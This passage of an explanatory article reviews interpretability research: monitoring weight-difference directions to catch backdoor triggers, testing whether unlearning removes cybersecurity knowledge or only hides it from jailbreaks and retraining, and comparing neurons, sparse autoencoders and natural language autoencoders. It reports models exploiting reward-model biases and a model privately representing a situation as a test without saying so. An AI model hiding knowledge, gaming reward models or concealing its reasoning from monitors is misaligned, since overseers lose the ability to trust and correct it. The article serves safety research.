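Δ*W* = *W*(finetuned) − *W*(base) = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

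Each **u** is a direction that the change can add to the residual stream, and σ measures its strength. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each layer's attention output matrix and the top 20 from its down projection. That makes 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model, compared with about 459,000 neurons.

They then monitor these directions while the model is in use. For each direction, they record the range of cosine similarities with the model's activations so far and flag any text that falls outside it. False alarms become rarer as more texts are processed. With *t* directions and *n* ordinary texts, the chance that the newest text sets a record is at most about 2*t*/*n*, because each direction has two records, the highest and the lowest similarity, and each text is equally likely to hold either one. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts.

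The method flagged between 56 and 100% of responses to backdoor triggers the first time they appeared, with false alarms on at most about 1% of ordinary conversations. It worked best on LoRA adapters, where it caught every response for four of the five kinds of trigger. On models with all their weights finetuned, it caught an average of 99, 73 or 56% of responses, depending on the trigger. One likely reason is that a rank-16 adapter can change a matrix in at most 16 directions, so the top 20 capture the whole change, while full finetuning can spread it over thousands. Neuron audits may also work less well on fully finetuned models, since the Fellows tested them only on adapters.

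The exception among the adapters had trigger words that included "2024" and "OpenAI." Both appeared often in the ordinary conversations that set the normal range, so the trigger's effect already counted as normal, and the method caught only 67% of the responses. With different trigger words, the method did much better. A trigger such as "2027" could easily cause the same problem.

*Watch the Weights* also describes a more open-ended audit, in which the researchers read the conversations that produced the most extreme values along each direction. In three commercial or widely used chat models, they found several apparent priorities of the developers' finetuning, including marketing strategy in OLMo and Llama, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in OLMo and Qwen. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could trace these topics to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations.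 Nobody had planted these behaviors for the test, so the results are better evidence about real finetuning than an audit of model organisms, though finding that a model was trained on marketing falls far short of detecting deliberate deception.

Such an audit can find only behavior that appears in the collected conversations. If none of them mentions 2027, none will show the model talking about Israeli cuisine. The directions also come without descriptions. Neurons have an advantage here because their readings exist before anyone runs the finetuned model. Used as a monitor, however, *Watch the Weights* could flag the first conversation in which the trigger appears, without anyone having to interpret the change correctly.

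Anthropic has also built an auditing tool that doesn't start from a comparison with the base model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The tool requires training two copies of the model, and it describes only activations from text that someone has run through the model. An auditor who suspects a rare trigger could use neuron readings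 to guess the trigger, then use a tool like this one to examine how the model processes it.

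## Checking whether unlearning removed the knowledge

Unlearning is finetuning meant to make a model unable to help with something, such as an attack on a computer network, while preserving its other abilities. Since the result is a finetuned model, Shone and Dunlap could compare its neurons with those of the base version, as in their audits. They did this for public models that had already gone through unlearning for cybersecurity.

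### Why refusals aren't enough

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a jailbreak can get around a refusal because the model still has the information. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard, since even a jailbroken model can't reveal what it no longer has. They intended it mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private and can run unlearning before anyone uses the model. A developer could instead filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but that means repeating pretraining, and customers allowed to finetune the model could put the knowledge back.

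The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for measuring progress in unlearning. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as the components of an attack. According to Xinzhiyuan (新智元), the cybersecurity part, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 questions. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

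Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't think a high score necessarily makes a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working attack. Shone and Dunlap's results undermine the inference from low scores.

The way unlearning works already gives some reason for doubt. The simplest methods reverse ordinary training. Gradient difference, in the form that Deeb and Roger (2024) tested in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, minimizes

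loss = −(loss on the texts to forget) + α × (loss on the texts to keep).

The first term rewards the model for predicting the forbidden texts badly, and α sets how much its other abilities count. With α at zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. NPO is a more stable relative of gradient ascent, SimNPO simplifies NPO, and TAR is also meant to make the model resist later finetuning. A model can lower this kind of loss by losing the facts or by no longer expressing them, and the formula doesn't favor losing them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that these methods assume a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows.

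### A wrong letter and a right answer

In the usual test, the model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. The two tests can give different results on a question like this harmless, made-up one: what does the S in "HTTPS" stand for?

| Option | Letter, after unlearning | Answer text, before | Answer text, after |
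|---|---|---|---|
| A. Simple | 31% | 0.5% | 1% |
| B. Secure | 22% | 96% | 8% |
| C. Standard | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| D. Server | 21% | 0.5% | 2% |

The model picks A, so the usual test counts the fact as forgotten. The probability of "Secure" has fallen from 96% to 8%, but it is still well above that of the other three words. To pick a letter, the model must also compare the options and connect the best one to its label. Unlearning can break that extra step and leave the association between HTTPS and "Secure" in place.

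Comparing the probabilities of answer texts requires correcting for length, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of ten tokens at 50% each gets about 0.1%, while one of two tokens at 10% each gets 1%. The right answer may also sound the most natural, so a model that had never learned the subject could rank it first more often than the 25% expected by chance.

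Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, Xinzhiyuan reports. Some of the unlearned models had scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on the lettered version. Luck can't explain the 14 models' results, because a model that had originally answered 900 questions correctly and was now guessing would rank the right answer first on about 225 of them, with a standard deviation of 13, well short of the 450 it would need to exceed. Part of the gap could arise because the correct answers sound more natural, and running the same test on a model that was not trained on the subject would be the best way to measure how much.

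### Two ways to hide an answer

In one of the two patterns found by comparing neurons before and after unlearning, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the rest of the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test produced this pattern. Shone and Dunlap liken it to a backdoor, with the forbidden subject as the trigger.

At least one method produces this disturbance by design. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called CUT, also known as RMU (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026), with their benchmark. It pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction on hazardous text while keeping them close to the original on harmless text. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, found that RMU mostly works by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream in hazardous contexts, and that removing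 the junk mostly made the model coherent again.

This may also explain why earlier evidence conflicted. Li and colleagues considered their method robust partly because linear probes couldn't recover the unlearned knowledge from the model's activations. Deeb and Roger later pointed out that people could still jailbreak such models, so the knowledge had to still be in them. A probe reads activations, so if prompts about the forbidden subject fill those with junk, the probe will fail even though the weights that store the facts are intact.

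After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the model still seems to work out the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it near the output. Xinzhiyuan reports that a group of neurons already active on all kinds of text fired 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and up to hundreds of times as strongly with TAR. Such neurons are unlikely to hold particular facts about cybersecurity, but their stronger firing could suppress an answer without changing the neurons that produced it.

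In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. In the Fellows' traces, a single fact usually depended on between 44 and 273 neurons, so a few dozen are too few to have stored many separate answers. Those neurons more likely controlled whether the answers reached the output.

The results for two methods, K-FADE and CUT (presumably the method from Li and colleagues), are the most persuasive. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' internal state in one overall direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The right answer differs from question to question, so a single correction applied to all of them couldn't have supplied the answers, and the models must still have contained them.

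The same figures suggest that 14 is an undercount. These models put the correct answer first on only 32 to 47% of questions. If both results use the same questions, that would fall short of "most" and place these models among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, even though cancelling one shift brought back most of the answers. Some of the other models in that group may really have lost the knowledge, or they may hide it in a way that nobody has looked for.

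### Testing unlearning from the outside

Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion two years earlier without examining any neurons. They start from a strict definition. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when the two share no information:

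*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they approximated it with an experiment. They made a model, usually Llama 3 8B, unlearn a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining can't teach the model the facts it is tested on, so if they come back, unlearning had only hidden them. The measure is

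recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

If the original model reaches 80% and the unlearned model 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment with RMU, unlearning was so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

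The results were different for facts that the researchers had added by finetuning. They taught a model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. This is close to what complete removal would look like, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on finetuned facts can make unlearning look better than it is.

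Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), posted a week after the Fellows' work, describes a paper that tested unlearning on finetuned facts and still found leaks, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers finetuned a small Llama model on facts about 200 fictitious authors, then used four finetuning-based methods to make it forget two of them. On plain questions, the best method scored 0.999 out of 1 for forgetting, meaning the model behaved almost exactly like one never trained on those two authors. Another language model then wrote eight kinds of manipulative prompts, including role-play and false claims of authority, and a third judged how much each reply revealed. Depending on the unlearning method, 72.8% to 84.3% of replies counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning.

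Those percentages are probably too high as estimates of what the models still knew, because some answers were easy to guess. In the paper's showcase example, a model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which can be guessed from the surname. Another question is about an author's gender, which is also easy to guess. The judge also counted any reply with a leakage score above 0.2 as a leak, and it mistakenly gave 0.739 to a reply that invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies found leaks in six and the judge found leaks in seven, but they agreed on only seven of the ten replies. Measuring the leak rate of a model that had never read about the authors would show how much guessing contributes.

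Some leaks are hard to dismiss, though. One model reproduced, almost word for word, the statement that the invented author had won the Prix Goncourt. Gupta and colleagues also compared the methods' leakage scores on the same questions and kinds of prompt. The correlations between methods ranged from about zero to 0.29, so how much one unlearned model leaks on a question is a poor guide to how much another will leak.

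The three approaches have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Gupta and colleagues' models may have been guessing, but lucky guesses don't explain why cancelling one shift would restore answers to cybersecurity questions. The Fellows' comparison of answer texts involved no retraining, so its result can't come from new facts a model learned during retraining.

### When hiding is good enough

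Some unlearning methods may work, since the finding covers only "most of the methods tested." The 23 are models rather than methods, and several may come from the same method, so 14 of 23 isn't the failure rate of unlearning methods in general. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that the robustness of unlearning depended heavily on which parts of the model the researchers trained. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) introduced a method that tries to target only the unwanted knowledge, and tested it with a retraining attack modeled on Deeb and Roger's. Developers can therefore design new methods to meet this harder standard, and the public models that Shone and Dunlap examined may not represent the best methods.

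Ranking the right answer first shows only that a model can recognize a fact among four options, which is easier than producing it unprompted and much easier than using it in an attack. In the HTTPS example, the model would output "Secure" only about one time in twelve.

Blocking an answer can be worthwhile even if the knowledge remains. Someone who can only type into a chat window can't adjust neurons or cancel a shift in the residual stream, so they need a working jailbreak. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to get, but add that people tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. The protection is much weaker for a model with public weights, because anyone can download and retrain it.

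Actually removing cybersecurity knowledge also has a drawback, because much of it is useful to defenders. Li and colleagues suggest that companies could give the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved security professionals. Neurons that take part in many facts make it even harder to delete only the harmful facts.

### What an acceptance test should measure

Deeb and Roger recommend that developers first declare whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach. A claim of removal requires several measurements, because very different models can get the same score on lettered questions. These are made-up results for four versions of one model:

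| Version | Correct letter | Correct text ranked first | Untaught facts after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 65% |
| Knowledge hidden | 26% | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| Model broken | 25% | 26% | 60% | 27% |
| Knowledge removed | 25% | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The last three rows are indistinguishable in the first column, but the general knowledge column shows which model is broken. Models do break this way in practice. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), an article about unlearning in models that handle images, describes a model that had been made to forget a person's private details with an existing method. When asked where the person lived, the model repeated a single word. It gave the same word when asked about the hair color visible in a photo. A test that counted only leaked details would have given this model an excellent score.

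Tests of retained ability should cover subjects close to the forbidden one. A model that has unlearned how to attack a network should still be able to explain how to secure it, and a broad test of general knowledge might have too few questions on computer security to reveal the loss of that ability.

For the column on answer texts, 25% is too strict a floor because some answers are easy to guess. A better comparison is the score of a model that never learned the material. Such a model is easy to train when the material is about invented authors, but very expensive when the knowledge comes from pretraining, so a tester may have to settle for a smaller model trained on filtered text.

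Testers should also report the worst result over many ways of asking. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds such a measure to the usual WMDP scores, taking the highest accuracy that any single jailbreak in a varied set achieves over all the questions. Counting a question as known whenever any of ten prompts got it right would inflate the score, because a model that guessed independently among four options each time would seem to know 94% of the answers (1 − 0.75¹⁰). *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also scores leakage separately from forgetting, along with retained knowledge and how well an outsider can audit the result.

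A model that passes all of these tests might still be hiding the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case, a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But they expect that retraining could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate place. Examining the internals would be most useful for such a model, because a tester could check whether the right answer still forms in the middle layers and whether the neurons that used to support it have changed.

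## Choosing between neurons and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can do most of what Shone and Dunlap used neurons for. Researchers have used SAE features to detect concepts, steer models and look for hidden goals. But the Fellows point out that an SAE, unlike neurons, requires extra training. How much this matters depends on how much training it takes and whether its features are better than neurons.

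### What a dictionary costs

If **x̂** is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations **x**, from feature directions **d** with strengths *f*, training minimizes the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + …).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty on every active feature, and λ sets its weight. Without the lengths ‖**d**‖, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this objective on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and showed that the method also works on a full-sized model.

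The sparsity penalty makes the reconstruction slightly wrong even in the simplest case, where **x** contains one concept with strength *a*, along a direction of length 1. If the autoencoder records the strength as *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the autoencoder records a strength of 4 as 3.5 and a strength of 0.4 as 0.

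The sparsity penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents "red" and "car" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the training text often mentions red cars. With separate features for the two concepts, the penalty is 2λ for each red car. A single "red car" feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favors it if the dictionary has room, even though the model represents the two concepts separately. This may be one reason why larger dictionaries have more features for the same concept. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

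Nobody knows in advance how large a dictionary should be, and larger ones waste more of their capacity. In the largest one, 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features in it for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

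All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer autoencoders may have narrowed this gap. Neurons don't have this problem, because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add.

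Dictionaries are also large. Arora and colleagues used public ones for Llama-3.1-8B that are eight times as wide as the residual stream, which makes 32,768 features per layer. Each layer's dictionary has about 268 million weights, so a set for all 32 layers has about 8.6 billion, more than the model itself. Both methods then need descriptions, about a million for the features and about 917,000 for the model's 459,000 neurons, which have one for each sign. The extra work in using autoencoders is therefore training them. Someone has already done this for popular models such as Llama, but not for most of the finetuned versions that people upload.

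### What a dictionary offers

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code but not to typos in English prose. Turning it up on correct code made the model report an error that didn't exist. Turning it far down on faulty code made the model predict the output as if the code had no bug.

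These features generally did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features that the researchers sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A single feature can apparently capture the combined contribution of many neurons, which makes it much more convenient to monitor or steer than a list of 200 neurons.

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and used the description to predict its activations on new text, and the features scored significantly higher. This test concerns only what makes a unit fire. The John neuron would probably do badly in it, although its output is easy to read. The result is good evidence for using features as detectors, but it doesn't show that neurons' outputs are harder to read than features' outputs.

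Learned features also did better than neurons in experiments with people, at least in image classifiers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants, whereas the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues relied on one person. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine for contrast, and were asked which of two new images belonged with the first group. They chose correctly more often when the unit was a feature from a learned dictionary than when it was a neuron. This advantage appeared in all three experiments, which used two networks, and was larger in deeper layers.

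The experiments' design somewhat favored the dictionary. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, this procedure would tend to pick out one of the two, which is easier to recognize than a mixture. The researchers also built their dictionary with non-negative matrix factorization instead of a sparse autoencoder, partly because they consider it more stable than training an autoencoder. Like the tests on Claude, the experiments examined only what activates a unit. Still, they suggest that someone who has to work out a neuron's meaning from its top examples alone would do better with a dictionary.

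### Two hundred neurons for a grammar task

A fairer comparison would use neurons and features for the same task and check the effect on the model. Arora and colleagues did this with subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars," a model should prefer "have" to "has," which requires matching the verb to "secretaries" rather than the nearer noun. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. In each pair, one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one.

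To build a circuit, they ranked all the neurons or features by their estimated importance and kept the highest. They then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured *m*, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong form:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with nothing).

"With nothing" means that every neuron or feature is fixed at its average. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with nothing and 4.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit and left the rest of the model free. The same formula then gives completeness, which should be close to zero. If *m* stayed at 4 without the circuit, completeness would be 0.75, which would suggest that other parts of the model could do the same job.

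Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than features, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. One was to measure the 4,096 coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons, instead of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other was the ranking method. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's importance by moving its activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, and averaging the gradients along the way. With this method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. The researchers then switched to RelP, which simplifies the gradient calculation with the same rules as the R-lens and also treats the attention pattern as fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness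 and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits. RelP also takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

The results on two Gemma 2 models were similar. In the smaller one, a dictionary four times as large didn't noticeably shrink the feature circuits. So at least on this task, much of the apparent advantage of features came from how researchers had measured neurons.

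The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each word, so the number of different neurons is smaller. Neuron 12,056 in layer 19, for example, ranks among the top neurons at three positions in the "secretaries" pattern. All the attention layers also keep running, so they are part of the circuit too. The feature circuits in the comparison could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra component, which helps them match the model without explaining anything.

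A small circuit can also be hard to read. The automated description of neuron 12,056's positive activations includes the token "podem," and the one for its negative activations includes "direct references to objects or concepts." The researchers had to read the passages to see that the neuron fires negatively on plural subjects in English. "Podem" also fits, since it is a Portuguese plural verb form meaning "can."

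Arora and colleagues had more success with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas," "say a capital" and "say Austin," which match the steps that Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to find in a different model. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

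This is strong evidence that neurons can reveal intermediate steps without a dictionary. But the diagram shows only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons (9%), which the researchers chose for their clear descriptions. Changing the group labeled "state" also did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

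### The part that neurons leave out

The grammar task also shows that any list of neurons will miss the role of attention. In "The secretaries near the cars," neurons at "secretaries" respond to the plural noun, and later neurons at "cars" favor a plural verb. Attention has to carry the information from one word to the other. RelP treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it can trace what passed between the words but not why the model attended to "secretaries" rather than "near."

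Sparse autoencoders are more flexible than neurons because researchers can train them on the output of attention or on the residual stream. A feature in the residual stream can represent a concept regardless of which component put it there, but it doesn't show which component did. Explaining why attention selected a word is a separate problem for features, as it is for neurons.

Features may also give a shorter summary of everything in a model's state. If the range that inneratom-ai found for Gemma 3 also applies to Llama-3.1-8B, the model would need roughly 3,000 to 5,400 neurons per layer on each token. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token on average. The comparison is rough, because the models and standards of accuracy differ. But it explains how neurons can match features on one narrow task but give a much longer list when the goal is to describe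 everything.

### From single tokens to whole conversations

Even a few hundred features per token are too many for a person reading a conversation to check. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in the June issue of *Circuits Updates* that short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or word choice and are unrelated to safety.

Their remedy is the turn-averaged SAE. They average the residual stream over the tokens in each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model, and train an SAE on the averages. If an ordinary SAE has 100 active features on each of 500 tokens, the reader has 50,000 activations to examine. An equally sparse turn-averaged SAE has 100 for the whole turn.

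In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what a reviewer would want to know. (The right answer is 88.)

The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Using only a turn's features, the judge picked it out from among ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain exact words from the text. It judged the turn-averaged features the more complete description 77% of the time. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for identifying what a message is about but worse for locating details. Averaging could easily hide a brief sign of trouble in a long message, as it could with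 a neuron's activations.

Averaging each neuron's activation over a turn would also be simple, but a researcher would have to average positive and negative activations separately so that they don't cancel.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the auditing tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, describe each activation in a few short paragraphs instead of listing units. Reconstructions from these descriptions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance, similar to the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, though the models and layers were different.

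The main attraction of the NLA is that an investigator doesn't need to know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

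Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This version had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits, and giving auditing agents the SAE didn't reliably help them. The NLA often described the habits as known biases of reward models. It had an advantage because it began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge, while the SAE learned its features from general text that didn't mention the biases.

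NLAs also generate made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a specific source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens. A neuron's contribution is a fixed calculation, so it can't contain made-up details, although the neuron's description can still be wrong.

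NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 1,000-token conversation at one layer takes around half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also suspect that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put the trigger into words even when methods that examine its mechanisms can detect it. Neurons look most useful in such cases, as in the audit that uncovered the Israeli cuisine backdoor. Nobody has yet compared NLAs and neurons on the same set of models.

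### Where the Fellows' work fits at Anthropic

The posts by Shone and Dunlap present two researchers' findings, not a company decision to replace sparse autoencoders. The Fellows Program has backed at least three ways of reading a model. Besides this work on neurons, it supported the work on turn-averaged SAEs, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented NLAs while he was a Fellow. Outside Anthropic, Tigges and colleagues make a more general case for neurons, arguing that neurons let researchers study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy."

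Ten days after the Fellows' posts, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from trying to explain models completely, a project that could have used either neurons or SAE features. The team now focuses on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, though the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defense. This direction is closer to NLAs than to neurons or sparse autoencoders. Part 2 of the Fellows' work still fits the new emphasis because it evaluates neurons by their usefulness for practical safety tasks.

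Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety. By that standard, the best tool depends on the job, and these are reasonable first choices on current evidence:

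| Task | Tool to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a known problem in large amounts of text | Trained classifier | Needs labeled examples |
| Search for a new problem without examples | Neurons | One neuron may respond to several subjects |
| Find what finetuning changed | Neurons, compared with the base model | Changes to attention are harder to see |
| Trace the steps behind a short answer | Neurons, ranked with RelP | Doesn't explain where attention looks |
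| Follow one broad concept | SAE feature, if a good dictionary exists | The dictionary may lack the concept |
| Get an overview of a long message | Turn-averaged SAE | Can miss brief remarks |
| Investigate strange behavior without a hypothesis | NLA | Expensive, and invents details |
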